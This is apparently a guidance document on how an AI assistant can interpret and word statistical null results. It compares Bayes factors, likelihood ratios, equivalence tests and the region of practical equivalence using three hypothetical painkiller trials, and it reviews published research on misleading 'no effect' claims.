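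## Measure how strongly the data favour no effect

Unlike an equivalence test, which gives a decision, a Bayes factor measures the degree of support. For a null result, the useful Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is no effect divided by their probability if there is one.

Statisticians write this ratio as BF01, where 0 stands for no effect and 1 for an effect. Values above 1 favour no effect, values below 1 favour an effect, and values near 1 favour neither. Someone who starts with even odds and sees a BF01 of 4 should end up 80% sure that there is no effect. Many papers print the inverse, BF10, so an assistant has to check which ratio a paper reports. A BF10 of 0.25 is the same result as a BF01 of 4.

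Researchers usually call a Bayes factor above 3 moderate evidence and one above 10 strong evidence, following reference values proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys. The strength of the evidence changes gradually around these values. In *Behavioral markers of motor reserve*, a study of movement that included older adults, two measures had Bayes factors of 2.8 and 3.8 in favour of no association. The researchers treated the two results as similar and did not claim that an association was absent in either case.

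A p-value cannot measure how strongly the data favour no effect. If there is no effect, every p-value is equally likely however large the study is, so collecting more data does not push p-values up. Bayes factors do respond to more data. Keysers, Gazzola and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Using Bayes factor hypothesis testing in neuroscience to establish evidence of absence*, simulated experiments with no true effect. The Bayes factor for no effect was above 3 in 40% of experiments with 5 observations and 86% of those with 100. They also invented two data sets about whether switching off a brain region makes rats freeze less at a tone they associate with shocks. Neither showed a significant reduction (p = 0.7 and p = 0.11), but the Bayes factor for no reduction was 4.5 in the first and about 1 in the second.

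### Calculate the Bayes factor

The hypothesis of no effect predicts that a trial's estimate will fall near zero, give or take its standard error. The hypothesis that there is an effect predicts nothing until researchers specify how large the effect might be. They do this with a prior, a probability distribution over the true effect, which they should choose before they see the data.

A convenient prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation t. If there is no effect, the estimate has variance SE². If there is one, the true effect varies with variance t² and the estimate varies around it with variance SE², so the estimate has variance t² + SE². Dividing the first normal density by the second gives:

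BF01 = √(1 + t²/SE²) × exp[-(z²/2) × t²/(t² + SE²)]

Here z is the estimate divided by its standard error. For the painkiller trials, t is 5, so about two-thirds of the plausible effects are within 5 points of zero. Trial B has an estimate of 1 and a standard error of 1, so the square root is 5.10, the exponential is 0.62, and the Bayes factor is 3.2. The Bayes factor is 1.6 for Trial A and 0.8 for Trial C. If an effect and no effect are equally likely beforehand, the probability of no effect becomes 61% after Trial A alone, 76% after Trial B alone and 45% after Trial C alone.

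The square root is the highest value the Bayes factor can reach, because the exponential is never more than 1. With this prior, a trial as imprecise as Trial A can't give a Bayes factor above 1.6, even if its estimate is exactly zero. For strong evidence of no effect, such as a Bayes factor of 10, a trial would need an estimate of almost exactly zero and a standard error of about 0.5, which takes four times as many patients as Trial B.

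### Why Trial B gives only moderate support

Trial B passed the equivalence test easily, with a p-value of 0.00003, yet its Bayes factor is only just above 3. The equivalence test measures the evidence against an effect of 5 points or more, whereas the Bayes factor measures how much better zero predicts the data than a spread of effects that includes 1 and 2 points. A true effect of 1 point fits Trial B's estimate better than zero does, and an effect of 2 points fits it as well as zero does. The data are therefore strong evidence that any effect is smaller than 5 points, but they can't distinguish a 1-point effect from none.

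A Bayes factor can also compare effects smaller than 5 points with effects of 5 points or more. With the same prior, the Bayes factor for Trial B is then about 24,000 in favour of the smaller effects. The factor of 3.2 is modest because it tests whether the effect is exactly zero, not because the method is Bayesian.

The two methods can also disagree the other way round. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, reanalysed 15 results from cancer biology that a large replication project had treated as null. For three of them, all from one paper, the original study had a sample of 514 and the replication 1,153. In these three, the data counted against an effect of exactly zero but fitted effects inside the equivalence margins. An assistant that reported only the Bayes factor would say there was an effect without mentioning that it was too small to matter by the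 chosen margin.

Equivalence tests and Bayes factors both showed weak evidence for most of the 15 results. Only four passed an equivalence test in both the original study and the replication, even with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations, and only one had a Bayes factor above 3 in both. The replication project had counted 11 as successfully replicated because neither study was significant. Pawel and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask which method is better, since an equivalence test controls error rates and a Bayes factor treats the two hypotheses evenly.

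### The prior can change the answer

The Bayes factors for the three trials depend on how large an effect the prior allows:

| Trial | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| B | 1.5 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

With t = 20, the evidence for no effect in Trial B goes from moderate to strong, although the data are the same. This prior puts about 80% of its probability on effects larger than 5 points. Effects that large fit Trial B's result poorly, so the comparison favours no effect more strongly.

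The change is more dangerous for Trial A. Its Bayes factor of 4.9 at t = 20 counts as moderate evidence for no effect, but its 95% confidence interval still reaches 8.8 points. An assistant that concluded from this Bayes factor that "the painkiller does not work" would still be making a false absence claim.

Replication Index's *Bayes-Factors in Favor of the Nil-Hypothesis are Meaningless* (2019) gives a similar example using a default prior recommended by the psychologists Wagenmakers and Rouder. The prior is a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, and its usual form puts half the probability on effects larger than about 0.7 standard deviations. The estimated difference was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from -0.35 to 0.45. The Bayes factor was 3.7 in favour of exactly zero, even though the data were compatible with a difference of 0.4. A preprint,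 *Bayes factors cannot provide evidence for the null hypothesis*, argues that such results show only that the data fit zero better than one particular alternative.

That is right, but it is true of every Bayes factor, and it is a reason to name the alternative rather than drop the method. Keysers and colleagues defend default priors because they make studies comparable, and recommend checking how the result changes under other reasonable priors. The result also depends on the direction of the alternative. For their first rat data set, the Bayes factor was 4.5 when the alternative allowed only a reduction in freezing, and 2.9 when it allowed a change in either direction.

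An assistant that reports a Bayes factor should therefore state the prior and explain why effects of that size are plausible. It should also recalculate with the prior's standard deviation halved and doubled. For Trial B this gives Bayes factors of 1.7 and 6.1, so the data favour no effect, but how strongly depends on how large an effect someone expected from the drug.

### The region of practical equivalence

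*Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (Kruschke, 2018) describes another Bayesian method, which does not give zero a special place. The analyst starts with a prior over all possible effects and updates it with the data to get the posterior. The analyst then finds the 95% highest density interval (HDI), which holds the 95% most credible values, and compares it with a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), which contains the effects too small to matter. For the painkiller, the ROPE runs from -5 to 5. If the whole HDI lies inside the ROPE, the analyst accepts "no effect" for practical purposes. If it lies wholly outside, the analyst rejects "no effect". Otherwise, the analyst makes no decision.

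With a normal prior and t = 5, the interval runs from -5.5 to 6.7 for Trial A, from -1.0 to 2.9 for Trial B and from -2.5 to 9.8 for Trial C. Only Trial B's interval is inside the region, as with the equivalence test. The posterior probability that the effect is too small to matter is 88% after Trial A, over 99.9% after Trial B and 66% after Trial C.

A wide prior distorts the interval much less than the Bayes factor. Raising t from 5 to 20 almost quadruples Trial B's Bayes factor but only moves its interval to between -1.0 and 3.0. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)* (Liao, Midya and Berg, 2019) shows how the two methods are formally related when the null hypothesis is a range of effects instead of a single point.

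However, a narrow prior can satisfy the rule before any data are collected. With t = 2, Trial A's interval runs from -3.3 to 3.7, which is inside the region, but 95% of the prior already lay between -3.9 and 3.9, which is also inside it. An assistant can catch this by applying the rule to the prior alone.

Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, showed that the rule can also give different verdicts on different scales, even with the same data and prior. In their example, a hamster correctly judges whether cheese is safe 32 times out of 47, and its owners regard any success rate between 47% and 53% as guessing. On the probability scale, the highest-density interval runs from 54% to 80%, so they can reject guessing. On the odds scale, the interval runs from 1.02 to 3.61 and overlaps the guessing range of 0.89 to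 1.13, so they can't decide. Converting to odds stretches the scale unevenly, which changes which values have the highest density.

Etz and colleagues suggest an interval that leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, because its limits convert correctly from one scale to another. For the painkiller trials, the two kinds of interval are identical because the posterior is normal on the pain scale. An assistant working with odds ratios or risk ratios should use the interval that Etz and colleagues suggest.

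Either version needs a justified region. Kruschke objects to basing it on the number of people researchers have the resources to study, which Lakens suggested as a last resort. Testing a new drug on fewer patients does not make it more similar to the old one.

### Non-significant trials in leading journals

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, applied a simpler measure to real trials. A likelihood ratio is a Bayes factor in which the alternative is a single effect size instead of a spread. They used the effect that each trial's researchers had assumed when they calculated how many patients they needed. Against a true effect of zero, the formula is:

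ln(LR) = A²/2 - zA

Here A is the planned effect divided by the standard error. With a planned effect of 5 points, Trial B's likelihood ratio is about 1,800 in favour of no effect, because the alternative no longer includes the small effects that fit the data well. Trial A's ratio is 1.6. Trial C's is 0.33, so its data are three times as probable under a 5-point effect as under no effect.

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron collected 169 non-significant primary results from 130 articles that six leading medical journals published in 2021. Of these, 91% favoured no effect over the planned effect. The likelihood ratio for no effect was above 10 for 69% of all 169 results, above 100 for 52% and above 1,000 for 30%. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron think research on a treatment should probably stop if the ratio is above 100 and opinion was evenly divided beforehand.

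P-values were a poor guide to these ratios. Half of the results with a p-value above 0.75 had a ratio above 100, as did 45% of those with a p-value below 0.25. The lowest ratio came from a trial of surgery on fetuses with a hole in the diaphragm. Survival was 27% higher in the surgery group, with an interval from 1% lower to 63% higher. The result was not significant, but it favoured the planned benefit over no effect by five to one.

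These likelihood ratios depend heavily on the effect the researchers planned to detect. A trial of a monitoring method for heart failure and a trial of the drug celecoxib for colon cancer had almost the same results, with hazard ratios of 0.88 and 0.89 and similar intervals. The heart trial's researchers had planned for a hazard ratio of 0.70, and its likelihood ratio was 9.6 in favour of no effect. The cancer trial's researchers had planned for a smaller effect, 0.79, and its likelihood ratio was about 1. With that same planned effect, the heart trial's likelihood ratio would have been 0.74, slightly favouring the monitoring method.

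Perneger and Gayet-Ageron acknowledge that researchers may exaggerate the planned effect so that a trial they can afford looks large enough. Trial A is so imprecise that its researchers could have claimed 90% power only by planning for an effect of about 13 points. Against that effect, its likelihood ratio is 87 in favour of no effect, but the trial is still inconclusive about an effect of 5 points. Any trial that has 90% power for its planned effect and then estimates exactly zero will have a ratio of about 190. Ordinary planning and an estimate near zero can therefore explain some of the large ratios in the sample. These ratios are good evidence against the planned effect, but a smaller effect might still be worth having.

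This seems to happen often. *A new look at p values for randomised clinical trials* analysed 23,551 trials and estimated that most had far less power to detect the actual effects than the 80% or 90% their researchers had planned for, and that non-significant results often corresponded to important effects.

*Revisiting the Analogy Between Clinical Trials and Diagnostic Tests* (Lewis and Viele, 2023), an editorial in the same issue, compared a negative trial to a negative diagnostic test. The comparison is helpful as long as readers remember what the test was looking for, since a scan that can detect only large tumours gives little reassurance about small ones. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron also advise considering the whole confidence interval, and note that readers can replace the planned effect with one they care about. An assistant should do so whenever the user has named a smallest effect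 that matters.

The most extreme ratios also need to be checked for errors. In a trial of omega-3 supplements against depression, the ratio was 10 to the power of 146. A calculation that assumes a normal distribution can produce such a number, but the chance of a mistake in the data or the analysis is vastly greater than the chance the ratio implies.

### Is any effect exactly zero?

Bayes factors for "no effect" usually test whether the effect is exactly zero, and some statisticians think this is the wrong question. In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) argue that effects are rarely exactly zero. Even if a treatment does nothing, patients' expectations or uneven dropout can produce a small difference between the groups. They add that no finite amount of data can distinguish a zero effect from a small one. In their analysis of about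 180,000 studies, they instead ask whether researchers got the direction of an effect right and whether a repeat of the study would succeed.

Supporters of testing zero reply that some theories predict it. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives the example of an invariance, where a theory predicts that something stays the same under different conditions. If zero predicts the data better than the alternative does, the data don't justify the alternative's extra complexity. This is a good reason to test zero when a theory predicts it, though even then a narrow region around the predicted value can serve much the same purpose. Kruschke's example is a quantity that general relativity predicts to be exactly 1 and that physicists have measured as 1 to within 0.00001.

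The dispute matters most for very large studies. Suppose the painkiller reduces pain by half a point, and trials of increasing size all estimate exactly that. With t = 5, a trial the size of Trial B gives a Bayes factor of 4.5 in favour of zero. With four times as many patients the factor is 6.1, and with sixteen times as many it drops to 2.7. With sixty-four times as many, the data favour an effect by 74 to 1. All four trials pass the equivalence test, and a patient who cares about 5 points should draw the same conclusion from each. The three smaller trials supported zero because it was a good approximation, even though it was false.

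For most decisions about treatments, it makes no difference whether an effect is exactly zero or tiny. An assistant should test zero when the user wants to know whether something happens at all. Even then, it should say that the data fit zero better than a stated alternative, because the Bayes factor compares zero only with that alternative.

### Match the method to the question

Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, separates methods that look for the absence of a meaningful effect from methods that look for the absence of any effect. An assistant can use the same distinction to choose a method from the user's question:

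| User's question | Method | Answer for Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Could the effect be large enough to matter? | Equivalence test | No, the trial rules out effects of 5 points or more |
| How probable is it that the effect is too small to matter? | Posterior probability inside the region of practical equivalence | Over 99.9%, with t = 5 |
| Do the data favour no effect over one particular effect? | Likelihood ratio | Yes, by about 1,800 to 1 over a 5-point effect |
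| Is there any effect at all? | Bayes factor with a stated prior | Probably not, but the support is only 3.2 to 1 with t = 5 |

If the user asks only whether a treatment "works", the assistant should start with the equivalence test, because people who ask this usually want to know whether the treatment is worth having.

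## Word the conclusion so that readers understand it

An assistant can interpret a null result correctly and still mislead the user with its wording. Researchers use several stock phrases to mean either "ruled out" or "inconclusive", so readers can't tell which they mean.

### "No evidence of an effect"

BMJ's *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (2013) reprints an essay in which the physician R. S. Braithwaite calls "there is no evidence to suggest" the six most dangerous words in evidence-based medicine. If only formal tests count as evidence, there is no evidence that looking both ways before crossing a street prevents deaths, because nobody has run a trial of it. Doctors use the same phrase for treatments whose trials were inconclusive and for treatments that trials have shown to have no benefit. Braithwaite found the phrase 3,055 times in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers, and warns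 that it could lead to patients being refused treatments that might help them.

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has published some that found no eligible studies. *Empty Reviews* examines such reviews. If an assistant summarised one of these reviews as "there is no evidence that the treatment works", the summary would be correct, but many users would think that the treatment had been tested and had failed.

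The phrase has also caused trouble in public health. *Learning from the Five Pandemic Mistakes We Keep Making* quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci on the World Health Organization's statement of 14 January 2020 that there was "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission" of the new coronavirus. Tufekci thinks the organisation should have said that transmission between people was increasingly likely, but that it had no proof because it had no access to Wuhan.

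The blogger Scott Alexander complains that science communicators say "no evidence" both of plausible claims that nobody has checked and of claims known to be false (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty*, 2021). His follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, discusses a *Financial Times* article that used the phrase when one study failed to find that the Omicron variant was less lethal. Forecasters on the website Metaculus treated the study as weak evidence against the claim, with a Bayes factor of about 1.5. They lowered their probability that Omicron was less lethal from 72% to 63%, and later raised it to 80%.

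Braithwaite suggests four replacements: the evidence is inconclusive and we don't know what is best; the evidence is inconclusive but other knowledge suggests a particular answer; the treatment has been proven to have no benefit; or the decision is a close call that depends on the patient. An assistant should also distinguish "nobody has tested this" from "trials have tested this but were inconclusive", because the user may want to look for a trial in the first case and read the existing trials in the second.

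Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, would keep the phrase. He imagines a trial of a drug for seeing in the dark, with 20 people in each group, and one person in each group can see in the dark. He warns against concluding that the drug "does not work" and praises writers who say they "did not find any evidence that the treatment worked". That wording is accurate, but it would be just as accurate if each group had a million people and there was still no difference. Burton says researchers could then conclude that, practically speaking, the treatment does not work. An assistant therefore needs wording that distinguishes the two trials.

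### Other phrases that hide the verdict

**"No significant difference"** is true of all three painkiller trials, although only Trial B rules out an effect that matters. In a 2004 *BMJ* editorial, Alderson describes a trial of two programmes to reduce HIV infection. One programme had the same infection rate as the control group, a ratio of 1.00. But the 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 1.58, so the programme could have cut infections by more than a third or raised them by more than half.

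Writers often turn "no significant difference" into a stronger claim. Carlin (2026), in *Tackling dichotomania (p<0.05) and other statistical diseases in pursuit of better science*, discusses a trial of the drug simvastatin whose researchers concluded that it "did not improve clinical outcomes". Patients who took it had 1.1 more days free of a ventilator, with an interval from 0.6 fewer to 2.8 more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 2.6 days, which is inside that interval. Carlin describes the result as uncertain evidence of a possible benefit. Cochrane Kidney and Transplant (2017) tells its review authors not to describe results as statistically significant or nonsignificant.

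**"Failed to show"** can make two compatible studies seem to disagree. *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference* uses an invented example of two experiments on an insomnia treatment. The first found a difference of 3.61 (p = 0.02) and the second a difference of 2.23 (p = 0.22). The second experiment supports the first, because the two estimates differ by much less than chance could explain, and combining them gives a difference of about 3.1 with a p-value of about 0.01. Readers could miss this if told only that the first experiment showed a benefit and the second failed to show one.

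"Negative trial" has no settled meaning. The *BMJ* shares Altman and Bland's objection to the term and tells its authors not to use it for studies that found no significant difference. Tanboga uses it for trials that exclude a worthwhile benefit, but for a Bayesian group in his comparison of terms, the closest equivalent is a high probability of harm. "Neutral" is even less consistent, since some statisticians use it to mean "negative" and many avoid it.

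**"Trend towards significance"** suggests that the result would have become significant if the study had continued, which nobody can know. The medical journal *JAMA* bans the phrase. Carlin lists dozens of variants, including "close to the limit of significance" for a p-value of 0.17. Writers who use these phrases are often trying to say something true, that the data lean one way. *Area under the likelihood curve as a measure of evidential weight* examined 1,108 Cochrane meta-analyses with p-values between 0.05 and 0.20 and found that the evidence nearly always favoured one direction, usually with a small effect. This largely follows from the p-values themselves. If all effect sizes were equally likely beforehand, a two-sided p-value of 0.20 would mean a 90% probability that the effect is in the direction observed. An assistant can convey the lean by giving the estimate and its interval,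 which also show how large the effect might be.

### The GRADE statements

Cochrane reviewers have standard sentences for reporting results. They come from the GRADE Working Group, which developed a widely used system for rating medical evidence. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, in *Informative statements to communicate the findings of systematic reviews of interventions*, wanted to replace confusing phrases such as "possibly large but non-significant results". The current version, by Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, combines the size of the effect with the certainty of the evidence. For a painkiller, the main options are:

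| Certainty | Moderate effect | Trivial effect or none |
|---|---|---|
| High | It reduces pain | It results in little to no difference in pain |
| Moderate | It probably reduces pain | It probably results in little to no difference in pain |
| Low | It may reduce pain | It may result in little to no difference in pain |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about its effect on pain | The evidence is very uncertain about its effect on pain |

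For a large effect, reviewers write "a large reduction", and for a small but important one they add "slightly".

Reviewers first rate certainty, lowering it for imprecise results, flaws in the studies, disagreement between them, signs that some results went unpublished, and evidence from patients or outcomes other than those in question. Then they judge the size of the effect against thresholds, preferably in absolute terms. A treatment that cuts hip fractures by 16% prevents about 3 fractures per 1,000 people if 20 would otherwise have one, and 32 if 200 would. Santesso and colleagues call the first effect small and the second moderate to large.

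Reviewers should choose the size category from the estimate, not the interval, because the interval already counts towards certainty. Suppose a treatment improves quality of life by 1.5 points, with an interval from -1.2 to 4.2, and an improvement of 1 point is enough to matter. If the certainty is low, reviewers should write that the treatment "may increase quality of life". This rule keeps them from treating every interval that includes zero as "no effect".

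However, the rule can produce a misleading sentence when the estimate is small and the interval is wide. If the painkiller trials are otherwise sound, the rule gives "results in little to no difference in pain" for Trial B, which is right. If imprecision lowers the other two trials to low certainty, it gives "may reduce pain" for Trial C and "may result in little to no difference in pain" for Trial A. The wording for Trial A is defensible as a best guess, but a user could easily take it as a mild form of "it doesn't work", even though the interval reaches 8.8 points. When the interval includes effects that matter, an assistant should report the interval next to the GRADE sentence. Santesso and colleagues also allow reviewers to report the estimate, its interval and the certainty rating instead of a standard sentence.

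"May" is a weak word in any case. *An Uninformative Truth* criticises a drug company's claim that "supportive but not conclusive research" shows that omega-3 fats may reduce the risk of heart disease. The claim would be just as true if it said "may or may not". Some people in a survey by Santesso and colleagues made the same complaint.

A certainty rating also leaves out why the evidence is weak. An early version of the GRADE statements used different words for evidence that was only imprecise and evidence that was both imprecise and at risk of bias, but the group dropped the distinction. An assistant should still make it, because a larger trial would fix imprecision but not a flawed design.

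### How well readers understand the wording

Researchers have written far more advice about wording than they have tested. *Approaches for reporting and interpreting statistically nonsignificant findings in evidence syntheses* (Sharifan, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 publications, 15 of them editorials or opinion pieces. Fifteen publications dealt with confidence intervals or similar ranges, six with Bayes factors, three with likelihood ratios and two with equivalence tests. Nine discouraged claiming that there is no effect because a result is nonsignificant, but the review recorded language that accepts the null hypothesis in 14. Sharifan and colleagues found no consensus, and nobody had tested any of the proposed methods with their intended users.

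The publications disagree about basic wording as well as methods. An earlier edition of Cochrane's handbook warned against both "no evidence of effect" and "evidence of no effect" because authors often misuse them, but Burton teaches readers to use that distinction. The *BMJ* prefers "this study found no effect" to "there was no effect", advice that Carlin calls muddled. The preferred wording limits the claim to one study, but many readers would probably still conclude that the treatment does nothing.

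Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people, mostly specialists in reviews or guidelines, about the GRADE statements and reported the answers of the 91 who were not working on the project. For a result close to zero, 20% found "little to no difference" unacceptable, while 35% to 40% found "does not reduce" unacceptable. Many commented that nobody should write "does not" about such a result, but the phrase stayed on the list because the cut-off for revising a statement was 40%. "The evidence suggests" also stayed, as a phrase for low certainty, although 57% had found "suggests" unacceptable. The survey did not test what people understood the statements to mean.

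Medical professionals have trouble interpreting results. Lai, Teng and Lee (2011), in *Interpreting systematic reviews*, showed 95 Malaysian hospital staff and 35 medical students the abstracts of four Cochrane reviews with the conclusions removed. Participants chose a conclusion from six options, each combining a direction of effect with a strength of evidence. They picked the best option 30% of the time overall, but only 25% and 20% of the time for the two reviews that had not shown a benefit. About a third of the participants who had wrongly believed in the treatments in those two reviews changed their view, compared with 64% of those who had wrongly doubted a treatment that worked.

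The scoring may have understated how well readers understood the conclusions. Lai and colleagues treated "insufficient evidence" as correct only for reviews that had found no eligible studies, and all four reviews had found some. A reader who sensibly called an imprecise result inconclusive would therefore have been marked wrong. For a review of diuretics in pregnancy, the "best" answer was that the treatment "appears to be non-beneficial from limited evidence", which confuses evidence of no benefit with a lack of evidence.

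There is less evidence about lay readers. *Plain language summaries*, a systematic review, found few experiments. Most were small, and their participants were often students or highly educated. In the largest, which had 813 participants, adding a conclusion to the summary of a study whose findings were certain made no statistically significant difference to what readers learned. This result doesn't establish whether conclusions help.

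*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) found that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret general statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Language models often use such statements when they summarise research. A reader could take "the painkiller does not reduce pain", which has the same form, to cover every dose and every kind of patient. None of these experiments compared how well users understand "no evidence of an effect", "inconclusive" and "ruled out", so anyone choosing wording for an assistant should test it on users.

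### Summaries of the three painkiller trials

An accurate summary gives the estimate, the range of values still possible, the verdict and what would settle the question. In these examples, the smallest difference that matters is again 5 points on the 100-point pain scale.

| Trial and reader | Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A, expert | The painkiller had no significant effect (p = 0.80) and is no better than placebo. | The estimated benefit was 1 point (95% interval -6.8 to 8.8). This range includes both worthwhile relief and noticeable harm, so the trial is inconclusive. A trial with about seven times as many patients would have a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point benefit if there is one. |
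| A, patient | Research shows that this painkiller doesn't work. | We don't know yet whether this painkiller helps. People who took it did 1 point better out of 100, but the trial was small. The real average difference could be anywhere from about 7 points worse to 9 points better, and 5 points is enough to matter. A trial about seven times as big could probably tell us. |
| B, expert | The trial failed to show a significant benefit (p = 0.32). Larger trials are needed. | The estimated benefit was 1 point (95% interval -1.0 to 3.0). The trial rules out an average effect of 5 points or more in either direction. A larger trial would be useful only if a benefit of 1 or 2 points mattered. |
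| B, patient | There is no evidence yet that this painkiller works. | On average, this painkiller doesn't relieve pain enough to matter. People who took it did 1 point better out of 100, and the real difference is unlikely to be more than 3 points. It takes about 5 to matter. We don't need another trial unless you care about a very small improvement. |
| C, expert | There was a trend towards benefit that did not reach significance (p = 0.13). | The estimated benefit was 6 points (95% interval -1.8 to 13.8), which would be worthwhile. The trial rules out noticeable harm but is inconclusive about benefit. A trial with about seven times as many patients would have a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point benefit if there is one. |
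| C, patient | This painkiller made no difference. | This painkiller might help, but we can't be sure yet. People who took it did 6 points better out of 100, which is enough to matter. The real average difference could be anywhere from about 2 points worse to 14 points better. A trial about seven times as big could probably tell us whether it helps at all. |

Both misleading summaries of Trial B are missed absences. The misleading expert summary of Trial C gives the p-value accurately but leaves out the 6-point estimate.

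A trial with seven times as many patients as Trial C would probably detect a 5-point benefit, and if the drug did nothing, it would probably rule out a benefit that large. But if the true benefit were 6 points, showing that it exceeds 5 would take well over a hundred times as many patients as Trial C. An assistant should therefore not promise that the next trial will settle every question about the drug's benefit.

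### When the user wants a yes or no

Someone deciding whether to take a painkiller may find all of this too long, or suspect the assistant of avoiding the question. *Evidence-based health information from the users' perspective* reports that some test readers of health information from IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, were confused, disillusioned or mistrustful when the evidence was weak or there was no clear answer. One said that the assessment "does not have any value at all for me as a patient".

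Confident wording is also more persuasive. In *Communicating scientific findings with the public*, Hunsberger, Geraci and Vaid (2026) ran two experiments on correcting health misconceptions. Explanations with phrases such as "evidence suggests" changed people's beliefs, but those with phrases such as "this is proven" changed them more and seemed more convincing. This is a good reason to be direct about Trial B. For Trial A, the same effect would make a false claim of absence more harmful, because more users would believe it.

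Admitting uncertainty does not seem to reduce trust much in general. Ratcliff (2024) notes that telling people that evidence is preliminary usually leaves the source's credibility unchanged or improves it. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* reports two experiments that compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that disclosed uncertainties. In the first, according to The Communication Initiative, 2,928 UK adults were randomly assigned to read one of the two kinds of message about Covid vaccines. People with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found the balanced message slightly more trustworthy, according to the Harvard School of Public Health. The messages were about vaccines and nuclear power, not null results, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about an assistant that answers "we don't know".

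A short answer can still be accurate if it begins with the verdict. If a user asks whether the painkiller works, these answers would do:

- **Trial A:** "We don't know. The trial was too small to tell."
- **Trial B:** "No, not enough to matter."
- **Trial C:** "Possibly. It looked helpful, but the trial was too small to be sure."

The assistant can give the numbers afterwards if the user wants them. "Unknown" is as short as "no", so a demand for a one-word answer does not justify a false claim of absence. Tanboga quotes the statistician Frank Harrell, who gives "The money was spent" as an even blunter summary of an underpowered study.

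Users often want to know what to do, and an assistant can give definite advice even when the evidence is inconclusive. Braithwaite points out that it can make sense to use an unproven treatment if it is cheap and harmless and there is some other reason to think it helps, and to avoid one that is risky or expensive. After Trial C, an assistant could say, "We can't be sure it works, but it's cheap and safe, so it's reasonable to try it." If the drug had serious side effects, the assistant might instead advise waiting for a larger trial, even though the evidence of benefit would be just as inconclusive.

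## Know the errors in the research that models learn from

AI assistants learn from many research papers, and researchers often misread their own null results. The most common mistake is to treat a p-value above 0.05 as showing that there is no effect, which is one of the 25 misreadings that Greenland and colleagues list. Anyone who trains an assistant on research papers, or grades its answers against the papers' conclusions, needs to know how often those conclusions are wrong.

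### How often researchers write "no effect"

Several teams have counted how often papers misinterpret a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. Aczel and colleagues (2018) did this for psychology abstracts. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) covers the discussion sections of psychology articles. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* (Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues, 2023) covers titles, abstracts and results sections. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) reviewed clinical trials in leading medical journals, and *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) covers economics.

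| Source | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 599 articles from 10 psychology journals (2009, 2015 and 2021) that discussed a non-significant result | Any wording that implied the effect was absent | 81% |
| Murphy and colleagues | The same articles | Only claims about people in general | 58% |
| Aczel and colleagues | 137 statements in abstracts from three psychology journals (2015) | Claims of absence, about the participants or people in general | 72% |
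| Farrar and colleagues | 44 titles of animal behaviour articles | "No effect" wording | 84% |
| Farrar and colleagues | 278 reports of results in abstracts | "No effect" wording | 63% |
| Farrar and colleagues | 276 reports in results sections | "No effect" wording | 41% |
| Hemming and colleagues | 50 trials in four leading medical journals (2017 to 2020) with a non-significant main result | A conclusion in the abstract that the treatments did not differ | 56% |
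| Fitzgerald | 279 null claims in abstracts from five top economics journals (2020 to 2023) | A claim of no effect without any qualification | 73% |

Murphy and colleagues give two figures because some claims are only about the participants in a study. "There was no difference between the groups" is in the past tense and seems to describe those participants, while "Men do not have more self-control than women" is about everyone. Counting both kinds of claim gives 81% (95% interval 76% to 85%), and counting only the broader kind gives 58% (54% to 62%).

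There are good reasons to count the narrower claims as mistakes. Researchers run significance tests to learn about people in general, and "there was no difference" is false even about the participants unless the two averages were identical. But some authors may have meant "no significant difference", so 58% is the safer estimate of the share of articles that clearly made the mistake.

Both figures depend on difficult judgements. The coders chose the statement in each article that they thought best revealed what its authors believed. When an article contained both a correct and an incorrect statement, they usually chose the incorrect one. The figures therefore estimate how many articles contain a misreading, and the share of individual statements that are wrong is probably lower. Two coders agreed 79% of the time on whether a statement was a misreading, but only 58% of the time when they also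 had to say which kind it was.

The teams also used conflicting rules. Murphy and colleagues generally accepted "we did not find an effect", since it leaves open that the effect exists. Farrar and colleagues classified the same sentence as a "no effect" claim. The table therefore doesn't show that one field is more careful than another.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. In Farrar and colleagues' sample, flat claims of no effect became more common from the results section to the abstract to the title. Of 119 results that authors correctly called non-significant in the results section, they reported 67 as "no effect" in the abstract. Farrar and colleagues suggest that word limits and the rewards for bold claims may explain this. An assistant trained mainly on titles and abstracts would learn from the worst wording. Authors were more careful when they said what a result meant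 for their theory. Only 18 of 63 such statements were flat claims, and the rest had a hedge such as "these results suggest".

Correct wording was rare in psychology. Aczel and colleagues found that only 18% of statements simply reported that a result was not significant. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about 5% of articles explicitly discussed the possibility that the study had missed a real effect.

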